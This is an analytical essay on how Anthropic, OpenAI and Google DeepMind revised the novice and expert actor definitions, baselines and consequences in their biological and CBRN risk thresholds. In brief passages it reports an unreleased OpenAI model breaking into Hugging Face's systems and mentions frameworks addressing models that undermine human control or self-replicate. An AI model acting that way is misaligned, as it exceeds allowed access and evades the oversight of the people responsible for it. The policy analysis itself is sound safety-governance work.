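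The test does solve a problem with the old wording, "significantly help," which gives a tester almost nothing to measure. A model that summarizes papers already helps to some degree, and nobody has agreed on how much help is significant. Anthropic can now at least compare a model's work with that of top scientists. It can also identify what the model lacks, such as good judgment about which ideas to pursue, and explain why a specialist would still be necessary.

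The weakness of this test is that it depends on one theory of what stops people from making novel weapons. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had assumed that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that matters and that making a novel pathogen requires it. In a later commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz repeated that the new wording covers only substitution for experts. For example, a team that already has a specialist might use a model to avoid detection or to explore ten times as many designs, and either could make an attack more likely.

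Brent and McKelvey (2025) also doubt that expertise is as strong a barrier as developers assume. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the know-how that supposedly comes only from practice. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. But building a bomb is a poor guide to making biological weapons, and a single success doesn't show how many people tried and failed.

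Brent and McKelvey's argument applies to the new test, although they made it five months before the revision. If people can learn from written instructions much of what is thought to require practice, a model could do a specialist's job sooner than Anthropic expects. A team might also need the specialist less than Anthropic thinks, in which case a model could become dangerous well before it met the threshold.

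Anthropic may apply the test more broadly than its wording requires. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the group MCNAIR, describes an assessment that focuses on whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". Anthropic also still describes the danger in terms of help. According to the radio station WDBO, it said in a report on misuse that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could "meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research. If Anthropic counts acceleration, it would still worry about a state program that gets faster. But the threshold does not require Anthropic to count acceleration, and outsiders cannot tell how much would be enough.

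### What does crossing the threshold now trigger?

Anthropic changed the consequences of its thresholds even more than their wording. In version 3.0 of its policy, it argued that its earlier promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards could backfire. If one company paused while others with weaker protections continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

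Holden Karnofsky (2026) gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in a personal capacity. He led the rewrite at Anthropic and had begun pushing for it in February 2025, weeks before the company published CBRN-4. People generally took the old policy to require Anthropic to protect a model's weights from state-backed programs once the model reached CBRN-4. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing its highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He concluded that these goals were "not close to achievable".

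The old rule could also have distorted testing. If Anthropic had announced that a model had reached CBRN-4, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have seriously harmed the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His admission deserves weight because he is an insider, and it is a reason to be careful with any finding from 2025 that a model was below CBRN-4.

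Karnofsky explained why Anthropic softened the consequences, but not why it stopped naming states. The two changes may still be connected. A threshold about helping state programs raises the question of how to keep states from stealing the model, and Anthropic no longer wanted to promise an answer. However, it still recommends that the industry protect models at the expert threshold from even well-resourced attackers, so it has not dropped the goal altogether.

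The consequences now differ between the two thresholds. At the novice threshold, Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendations for the industry. It makes no such prediction at the expert threshold. There, it plans to extend its protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, work out how governments could detect and respond to them early, and share its conclusions with policymakers.

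Even this smaller plan has drawbacks. In February, Anthropic had not yet extended its strongest filters to all uses that might contribute to novel weapons, and it warned in its *Risk Report* that doing so could slow beneficial research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would bring benefits that outweighed the burden on society. Anthropic had less reason to want a high bar once crossing it no longer meant a pause, but it still had some, because a model that crossed the bar would need filters that could frustrate legitimate biologists. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the wording of the disputed May revision.

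Crossing the expert threshold does not commit Anthropic to a delay. Anthropic still promises delays in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But those promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could help a small team build a weapon worse than COVID-19 without triggering those promises. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgment.

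Anthropic's remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report discussing whether its models have crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether its protections match its recommendations for the industry. If the argument that risks across the industry are high but Anthropic's own models add little to them plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, although the trust can now request an outside review at any time.

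It is unclear whether disclosure can replace a promise to stop. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks much stronger than they would otherwise have been. He thinks the pressure to strengthen them came mostly from a public goal that the company's leaders supported, rather than from the threat of a pause. The evidence for this comes from the novice threshold, where the goal turned out to be achievable. GovAI agrees that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. But it notes that risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

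## How did OpenAI divide novices and experts between its risk levels?

In its first framework, OpenAI put experts at three of its four risk levels, alongside people with much less training. The division has been simpler since April 2025. High covers models that help novices make known weapons, and Critical covers models that help experts develop highly dangerous new ones or that can do the work without a person. OpenAI made this change mostly by deleting clauses. It explained why it dropped the Medium level and moved nuclear and radiological weapons elsewhere, but gave no reason for deleting a clause about experts from High or one about untrained people from Critical.

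The table compares the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with those in version 2, from April 2025. Where a level has several rows, a model reaches that level by meeting any one of them.

| Version and level | Actor | Weapon | Degree of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, Medium | "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" | Known CBRN threat | "meaningfully improved assistance" | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines |
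| Beta, High | An expert | "novel threat vector" | Enables the expert to develop it | Not stated |
| Beta, High | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | Any CBRN threat | "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables them to create it | Not stated |
| Beta, Critical | An expert | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Enables the expert to develop it | Not stated |
| Beta, Critical | "anyone" | Known CBRN threat | "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables them to create it | Not stated |
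| Beta, Critical | Nobody, once the model has tools and equipment | "regulated or novel CBRN threat" | Completes all the engineering or synthesis itself | Not stated |
| Version 2, High | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create it | Unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021" |
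| Version 2, Critical | An expert | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Enables the expert to develop it | Not stated |
| Version 2, Critical | Nobody, once the model has tools and equipment | "regulated or novel biological threat" | Completes all the engineering or synthesis itself | Not stated |

### December 2023: experts at three levels

The beta is easier to follow as two scales. In the first, the weapon stays roughly the same and the actor's skill falls. A model is Medium if it helps experts make a known weapon, High if it enables people with basic training to make a weapon, and Critical if it enables anyone to make one. In the second, the actor is always an expert and the weapon gets worse, from a known one at Medium to a novel one at High and a highly dangerous novel one at Critical. A Low model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.

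OpenAI gave a short reason for each level. At Medium, it thought that a model might help people learn critical information faster, but that the risk was limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". In other words, an expert needs the help less and has a career to lose. The first reason makes sense for known weapons. But fear of losing a career should deter an expert at least as strongly from building something far worse, and OpenAI did not mention reputation at High or Critical. Many people with the relevant training also have no reputation to protect.

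At the High level, OpenAI described help for people with basic training as "a major increase in accessibility", especially for biological and chemical weapons, whose material requirements are less demanding. It gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training, which is much less than the STEM degree in Anthropic's later threshold. Helping experts create a novel weapon worried OpenAI mainly because even a weak one would be "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which vaccines and other defenses would be much weaker or would not exist. The expert clause gave OpenAI an early warning that a model was approaching Critical.

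At the Critical level, an expert can use the model to develop something comparable to a new "Class A" agent, the most dangerous class in a ranking by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). OpenAI thought such an agent could kill millions of people. OpenAI also included untrained people at this level because enabling them would "maximally extend accessibility", and it included automation because that could allow attacks on an unprecedented scale. The automation clause is the only one without a human actor. Someone would presumably have to connect the model to laboratory equipment, but OpenAI did not say who.

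OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. So in principle, a released model could give experts meaningful help with a known weapon but could not enable an undergraduate to make one.

OpenAI's hypothetical example of a model at Low also included tests of both groups, represented by professionals with doctorates in biology and undergraduates who had taken some biology courses. Each group would write plans for making a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model, and neither group would do better with the model. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them.

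### April 2025: known weapons at High, new weapons at Critical

In version 2, OpenAI defined its levels by whether the danger is new. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones create a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector". The division between novices and experts largely follows from this, because novices who can make known weapons add to an existing danger, while experts are the people most likely to create a new one.

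In the new High threshold, "counterfactual" refers to help that a person would not otherwise have had. "Novice" is more misleading, because OpenAI's novice already has a relevant technical background. OpenAI also removed the example of an introductory course, which made it less clear how much background it means. The threshold is easier to meet if novices are graduates than if they are people who have taken one course.

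OpenAI also did not specify how many novices have to succeed. The wording covers a model that enables one novice in a thousand to make a weapon as well as one that enables nearly all of them to do so. This difference could matter more than the exact definition of a novice.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", for example one "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent".
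- It "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then, "without human intervention", carry out "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a biological threat, whether that threat is novel or already regulated.

The expert clause is almost word for word the one in the beta. OpenAI does not specify the expert's employer, budget, team or deadline, whereas Anthropic has at various times specified a state program, a moderately resourced team and a team with millions of dollars. Under OpenAI's wording, a government scientist and a biologist working alone would both count as experts. OpenAI does not name state programs in the biological thresholds of either version, and version 2 describes the danger at High as more frequent attacks by "non-state actors".

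### What did OpenAI remove?

The table uses hypothetical models to show the effect of the deletions. Each model has only the ability described, and the table does not account for the change of baseline.

| What the model can do | Level in the beta | Level in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts make a known biological weapon | Medium | Below High |
| Enable an expert to develop a weak novel weapon | High | Below High |
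| Enable people with basic training to make a known biological weapon | High | High |
| Enable people with no training to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Enable an expert to develop a novel agent comparable to the CDC's top class | Critical | Critical |
| Make a regulated chemical weapon without human help | Critical | High, if a novice could set it up |
| Enable people with basic training to make a radiological weapon | High | Outside the two levels |

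Five of the seven models move to a lower level or out of the levels altogether, and none moves up.

In the change appendix, OpenAI wrote that it dropped Low and Medium because "those levels were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), added that the two remaining levels "map to specific operational commitments". This explanation is mostly right, because the beta did not require OpenAI to do anything when a model went from Low to Medium. But Medium was also the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model, so its definition described how much help a released model could give. OpenAI now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a much vaguer standard.

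When OpenAI removed the Medium level, it also removed expert help with known weapons from its thresholds. It gave no separate reason for this in the framework, its appendix or the announcement. The removal is defensible if experts gain little from such help, as OpenAI argued in 2023, but that argument was about the models of the time. A model that made experts much faster or more reliable would not reach High unless it also enabled novices.

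OpenAI gave no reason for removing the High clause about experts and novel weapons. It may have removed it because, under the new definitions, a weak novel weapon is not an existing danger, so it does not fit High, and it is not dangerous enough for Critical. But the beta included the clause because a weak weapon could be a warning of a catastrophic one. OpenAI no longer has a formal threshold for experts before Critical, the level at which it has promised to halt development.

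The loss may matter little for general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot that can help an expert invent a weapon can probably also help a student make a known one, in which case it would reach High anyway. The loss matters more for specialized models. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences, for example, might help an expert who knows how to interpret its output but not a student.

OpenAI also removed the clause about untrained people without stating a reason. A model that met that clause would still reach High, because a model that can guide someone with no training can also guide someone with a little. OpenAI would still need safeguards before releasing the model, but it would not have to halt development.

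There is a good argument for this deletion, although OpenAI did not make it. The people described in the beta's High and Critical levels differed by roughly one introductory biology course, and chatbots teach introductory courses well. A model that enabled students to make a weapon might soon have enabled any adult patient enough to learn the material, so it could have moved from High to Critical with hardly any change.

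The counterargument is that the number of people who can make a weapon also matters, because if everyone could make a known weapon, the total harm might exceed that from a few experts with a new one. OpenAI accepted this in 2023, when it treated maximum accessibility as a reason for its highest risk level. In version 2, a model that helps only with known weapons cannot move from High to Critical, however many people it helps.

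OpenAI also had an incentive to keep Critical narrow, because a halt in development would be very expensive and it wrote in version 2 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the wording. OpenAI kept the clause about people with basic training, and three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The company therefore still had to apply its High safeguards after the revision.

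OpenAI explained most fully why it removed nuclear weapons. It wrote that building a working weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialized equipment, and that the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It moved nuclear and radiological risks to its new Research Categories, which cover abilities it wants to study but does not yet track in the same way. If a model showed such abilities, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

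These reasons apply less to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't require fissile material or classified designs. OpenAI said only that it would study nuclear risks first because they were probably much more severe, and that this would inform its work on radiological risks.

In a smaller change, version 2 limited the automation clause to biological threats, whereas the beta's clause had covered any CBRN threat. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it would prioritize biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and that it would use the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a reason to test biology first, but it doesn't explain why a model that could make a chemical weapon entirely by itself should no longer count as Critical.

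### Is the change appendix incomplete?

Version 2 ends with an appendix titled "Change log", which lists twelve changes. Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it because it "is incomplete", in a commentary called *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The biological thresholds support this charge. OpenAI listed the end of Low and Medium, the new definitions of High and Critical, and the move of nuclear and radiological risks. It did not list any of the following:

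- the removal of experts with novel weapons from High
- the removal of untrained people from Critical
- the removal of chemical weapons from the automation clause
- the 2021 baseline

OpenAI was also vague about a change in how it tests for misuse. In the beta, it planned to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for each kind of misuse. In version 2, it still tests a version that rarely refuses, but it says the methods should depend on what access attackers will have, for example fine-tuning the model before releasing its weights. The tests may therefore assume an attacker who can only prompt the model, rather than one who can retrain it as in the beta, although someone who stole the weights could still retrain it. In the appendix, OpenAI described the revised approach as "more detail" and did not mention that it had dropped the general plan to fine-tune.

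The clause left out of OpenAI's list could have stopped the development of a model and is hard to call a minor detail, especially when the list includes a reduced emphasis on safety drills. However, OpenAI introduced the list with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete, and both versions are public.

OpenAI may have better explanations in its internal records. Under the beta, a team that wanted to change the framework had to write up the evidence for and against the change and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that advises the company's leaders. The beta did not require OpenAI to publish this write-up. OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to Mowshowitz's charge.

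Mowshowitz approved of the biological thresholds, writing that they "have been strengthened" and "now make more sense". They are clearer, but OpenAI also deleted some clauses. Because a model can reach a level by meeting any one of several clauses, deleting one means that fewer models can reach that level. Mowshowitz summarized the new clauses without comparing them with the old ones, and seems either to have missed the deletions or not to have minded them. Apart from the unclear definition of a novice, only the new baseline could make the biological thresholds easier to meet.

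### Why compare a 2025 model with the tools of 2021?

A fixed baseline prevents the threshold from rising as AI tools spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and that each new generation of models adds one percentage point. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, it would find a gain of one point every time and might never consider the help meaningful. Compared with the 2021 tools, the fifth generation adds five points.

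The beta was ambiguous about the baseline. OpenAI compared models with "existing resources", and its examples were textbooks and search engines. A reader could take this to exclude chatbots, or to include whatever was available on the day of the test. Version 2 sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021. The difference between the two readings grows every year as newer tools improve.

OpenAI did not explain why it chose 2021. A likely reason is that it was the last full year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI also gives the year as an example in one of the criteria a risk must meet before the company tracks it. The risk must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not already cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, "without access to frontier AI".

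For AI research, OpenAI measures models against the help its researchers had in 2024, not 2021. A model reaches High in that category if, compared with that baseline, it helps them as much as a strong research assistant would. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's models would already have been very close to that threshold with a 2021 baseline. The choice of year can therefore decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and OpenAI did not justify either year.

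A fixed baseline ignores what other models already offer. A model would count as High even if a novice could download an equally capable one without safeguards. In that case, OpenAI's restrictions may prevent few attacks while still getting in the way of biology students.

OpenAI deals with this problem when it chooses safeguards. Under version 2, it may relax them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. Three conditions apply:

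1. OpenAI judges that relaxing its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Mowshowitz considered this reasonable in some cases but worried that a company could easily use it as an excuse, particularly when the competitor's model is much weaker. That is a real danger, but OpenAI would at least have to announce what it was doing. If it included competitors' models in the baseline instead, its own model might never reach High, and the public might never learn that OpenAI had considered stronger safeguards.

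The comparison with 2021 will also become harder. Search engines now show answers written by AI, and many recent graduates used chatbots throughout their studies. To measure a model's help against a 2021 baseline, testers have to take modern tools away from a comparison group or estimate how people would have done without them. As time passes, the results will depend more on that estimate.

### 2026: the same novice and an unfinished rewrite

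In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts CBRN abilities into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High level, including the novice with "a basic relevant technical background" and the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 repeats the wording of its Critical level.

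Tier 1 brings back some of what OpenAI deleted in 2025. It covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information and models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts, which roughly combines the old Low and Medium levels. OpenAI did not restore the separate clauses about experts with weak novel weapons or about untrained people. A model that gave experts major help without enabling them to create a highly dangerous new agent would exceed minor uplift but fall short of Tier 3, so it is unclear where it would belong.

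In OpenAI's examples, a Tier 1 model may provide general information that an expert has to interpret before anyone can act on it. A Tier 2 model's help resembles talking to a specialist, and includes solving problems that a novice could not easily solve with the open internet or a manual. These examples are more informative than the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" because they describe what the novice gets from the model, but OpenAI does not say how many novices must succeed.

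The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although the new threshold is much lower, both documents are concerned with a novice who makes a known weapon.

OpenAI also promised to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update to the Frontier Governance Framework. If this rule had applied to the 2025 deletions, OpenAI would have had to explain them publicly, provided it considered them material. The promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could still change its High or Critical thresholds there without giving reasons, at least until it updated the Frontier Governance Framework to match.

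OpenAI announced the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on August 18, 2026, soon after its warning about Astra. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do. It described new rules for monitoring, alignment and the isolation of research systems, but did not mention biological weapons, novices or experts.

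The incident and the new rules are mostly about what a model might do while OpenAI is training or testing it, before any outsider can misuse it. The closest match in the biological thresholds is the automation clause, which has no human actor. OpenAI might therefore revisit that clause without changing the novice and the expert, but it has not said so publicly.

OpenAI's rewrite of the framework is later than the company once expected. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the source of that threshold. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the biological thresholds of April 2025 remain in force.

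## Why does Google DeepMind now describe actors by their resources?

Google DeepMind's first framework had one biological threshold for non-experts and another for people with doctorates. Since February 2025, Google has had a single CCL for all CBRN weapons that describes the actor by resources instead of skill. Google did not explain the switch in its announcements or changelog. The new description does support Google's security argument that people with few resources are unlikely to steal a model.

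The table splits the thresholds in all four versions into parts. The last column gives the security level Google recommends for the weights of a model that meets the threshold.

| Version | Actor | Help from the model | Harm | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024), amateur level | "a non-expert" | "significantly enabling" them to develop "known biothreats" | Could "increase their ability to cause severe harm" | None assigned |
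| 1.0, expert level | "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | "significantly enabling" them to develop "novel biothreats" | "an incident of high severity" | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" them "with dual-use scientific protocols" | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Level 2 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Level 2 |
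| 3.1 (April 2026), CCL | No change | No change | No change | Level 2+ |
| 3.1, TCL | Same as the CCL | Same as the CCL | "material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | None assigned |

### May 2024: amateurs and experts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* gave a short reason for each threshold. Google thought that many biological threats were out of reach for non-experts because non-experts did not know which ones were dangerous, or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model could fill these gaps by suggesting plausible attacks or giving detailed instructions, which could make society much more vulnerable to "fatal attacks by malicious amateurs".

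Google justified the expert level more by the weapon than by the person. It wrote that very few biological agents could do harm "of an exceptional magnitude", and that finding new or enhanced ones could raise the chances of "a very severe bio attack or accident". Mentioning accidents is unusual, and because they don't require a malicious actor, the reasoning also applied to a well-meaning laboratory that used a model to study dangerous viruses. Google's later CBRN thresholds do not mention accidents.

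Neither level covered an expert who wanted help with a known threat. Google may have assumed that experts needed little help of that kind, which was OpenAI's view in 2023, but it did not say so.

Google expected to add higher levels later. It had no thresholds yet for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it was already testing its models for dangerous abilities in those areas.

### February 2025: the expert level disappears

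Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the two earlier biological thresholds with a single CBRN threshold. A model met this threshold if it helped a low-resourced actor with "dual-use" protocols, meaning laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. As an example of how such an actor might cause mass casualties, Google gave the use of a self-replicating CBRN agent. Google measured the model's help against a world without generative AI and has kept that baseline since.

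Google did not explain why it removed the expert level, although it explained other changes in footnotes to the same section. In one footnote, it explained why it removed a threshold for autonomous models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Google said that its new section on misalignment covered most of that risk, and that its research did not suggest a need for stronger deployment safeguards against the rest. In another footnote, it explained why it changed how it applies deployment safeguards.

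Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three key updates: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. It does not mention experts, novel threats or the new description of the actor.

The new threshold still covered part of the expert level, because a biologist working alone without funding is a low-resourced actor. But it no longer covered well-funded experts, and it had no separate test for novel threats. A specialized model whose output only a well-equipped laboratory could use to enhance a virus would have met the expert level in 2024 but not the threshold that replaced it. As with OpenAI's removal of its High clause about experts, this loss of coverage probably matters less for general-purpose chatbots.

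Within three months, by contrast, Anthropic had added its threshold for state programs and OpenAI had kept experts at its highest level. Google is now the only one of the three without a separate threshold for experts. The name of its new threshold, "CBRN uplift 1", allows for a second level, but Google has not added one.

Two other edits in version 2.0 may help explain why Google chose resources, although Google did not connect either of them to its description of the actor. First, it extended the threshold from biology to all CBRN weapons. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and expensive equipment, so a doctorate is a poor way to tell dangerous people from harmless ones. Second, Google also removed skill from its cybersecurity thresholds. In 2024, one of them was about enabling "an amateur" to carry out severe attacks. Its replacement was about reducing the money or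 other resources needed for such attacks by at least a factor of ten. Google may have started to think about misuse in general in terms of the resources it requires.

### A poor expert and a wealthy novice

The next table shows whether each version covers five cases, including an unemployed microbiologist with no laboratory and a millionaire with no scientific training. The entries are based on the assumptions that "resources" means money and equipment and that the potential harm is large enough to count.

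| Who the model helps | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | CCL in versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor novice, known biological threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wealthy novice, known biological threat | Yes | No | Only if the novice's wealth counts as "medium" |
| Poor expert, known biological threat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poor expert, novel biological threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded expert team, novel biological threat | Yes | No | Only if its funding counts as "medium" |

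The millionaire can buy equipment and pay for many failed attempts but lacks knowledge, which is what a language model supplies best. The microbiologist has the knowledge but no laboratory, and a model cannot supply one, though it might suggest cheaper methods or save time. So a threshold based on resources can exclude the millionaire, whom a model would help a great deal, and include the microbiologist, whom it would help much less.

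This may not matter much, mainly because people with little money vastly outnumber millionaires. If a model can help a poor novice, the company needs safeguards anyway, and many of them will also stop a rich one. The model also adds less for a wealthy novice who could already hire an expert, though willing experts are hard to find.

Version 2.0 combined the two ways of describing an actor rather awkwardly. It described the actor as lacking resources, but the model helped by explaining scientific protocols, which helps someone who lacks knowledge. Google probably had in mind a person who lacks both.

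Google may also count skill as a resource. A group with three microbiologists is, in an ordinary sense, better resourced than a group with none. If Google uses the word that way, the unemployed microbiologist might be a "medium" actor. The glossary Google added in version 3.1 does not define "resourced", "low" or "medium".

Google's tests suggest that skill still matters, even though the published threshold describes actors by their resources. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "threat actor profiles" and "resource levels" as separate variables in Google's test questions. Outside testers told Google that the model might save time for technically trained users, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes made them do worse. The threshold doesn't establish which of these findings matters more, since both kinds of user could be short of money.

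### September 2025: "low to medium resourced actors"

The current wording of the CCL dates from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). Google widened the actor from "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced" and replaced the dual-use protocols with "reference scenarios". It did not define these scenarios in the framework, but it described how it used scenarios like them in its report on Gemini 3 Pro:

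1. Google looks for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers meaningful help. It draws on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgment of its own staff.
2. It estimates how much harm each scenario could cause and uses the estimates to set priorities. It admits that they are highly uncertain, because there is so little historical data.
3. Experts divide scenarios into stages. At each stage, they try to get information from the model that would help a specified actor more than the internet alone.
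4. Google combines the results with those of other tests. Its experts then judge whether they can rule out additional expected harm at severe scale.

The scenarios therefore contain most of what a reader would want to know about the actor. Google could add or remove a skilled actor there without rewording the threshold, much as Anthropic could change its private list of CBRN abilities without rewording its own.

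The other major change was from the actor's *ability* to cause mass casualties to the *expected harm*, which normally means the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Two imaginary models show the difference:

- Model A raises the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.1% to 1.1%. It adds 1,000 expected deaths.
- Model B raises the chance of an attack that kills 100 people from 10% to 60%. It adds 50 expected deaths.

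Model B fits the wording of version 2.0 better because it greatly increases someone's ability to cause what most people would call a mass casualty event. Model A fits version 3.0 better because it adds twenty times as much expected harm. Google has not said how much harm counts as "severe", so it is impossible to tell whether either model would meet the threshold. It is also unclear whether the expected harm must be severe or only the attack. For example, a model that added a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills a million people would add one expected death.

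Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies", but they did not discuss actors. Google gave a fuller reason two months later in the Gemini 3 Pro report, writing that its methods now assess expected harm in the real world "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". This responds to a weakness Google had acknowledged in version 2.0 of the framework, when it said it was unclear how far its thresholds "might translate to harm in real-world contexts".

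These reasons explain the new measure of harm fairly well, but not the new actor. Adding medium-resourced actors broadens the definition rather than sharpening it and, all else being equal, makes the threshold easier to meet. The move to expected harm could easily outweigh that effect. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's early-warning line for the CBRN threshold under the old framework, whereas the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0. This hints that the threshold became harder to meet overall, but Google had changed its tests as well as its wording.

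### April 2026: the same actors and less harm

In version 3.1, Google left the CCL unchanged and added the TCL below it. In a note added to the announcement of version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new tier would help Google "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". The TCL seems to be for models like Model B, which makes a small attack much more likely. It changes the scale of the harm but keeps the same low to medium resourced actors, so it does not bring back the expert level.

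A researcher at the think tank GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher welcomed the TCLs because they make Google manage risks before they become severe, but criticized Google for not explaining how "significant" CBRN harm differs from "severe" harm in practice. The researcher also suggested that Google could better justify its thresholds.

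The criticism is correct, and it matters because only reaching the CCL triggers a safety case and a recommended security level. Google also aims to share information with governments only when a model has reached a CCL and the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated. Google could fix the problem without publishing its scenarios by giving a rough number of deaths, as OpenAI does.

The changelog doesn't explain any of the earlier changes. Google lists six changes for version 3.1 but gives only publication dates for the three older versions. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, pointed out a small error in the 3.1 entry, which refers to CBRN "TCLs" in the plural although the framework defines only one.

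Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's site in late September 2026, according to Rijo. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, uses the new tier, with separate CBRN assessments for the CCL and the TCL.

### From the actor to the security level

In version 1.0, Google described five levels of security, from following ordinary industry practice to letting hardly any employee access the weights, but did not assign them to thresholds. It assigned security levels to thresholds in version 2.0, when it also began to describe actors by their resources. For the CBRN threshold, it recommended security in line with level 2 on RAND's scale, reasoning that a leak could be highly damaging but that "low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat".

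That argument would not have worked with the actors from 2024. Someone with no training in biology may still be able to hack into Google, and a novice with enough money could pay someone else to do it. A lack of resources makes it harder both to make a weapon and to carry out a theft. This is the most convincing explanation for the new description of the actor, but it is an inference.

Google's CBRN recommendation also depends more on the actor than its other recommendations do. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it still recommends a fairly low security level because automated defenses may improve too. It can't make that argument for CBRN weapons because it considers defenses against some of them hard to build. Its only stated reason for not recommending more security is that the actor is weak. If Google had kept a threshold for experts,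 including those with strong backing, it would have needed a different argument or a higher security level. There is no evidence that this is why it dropped the expert threshold.

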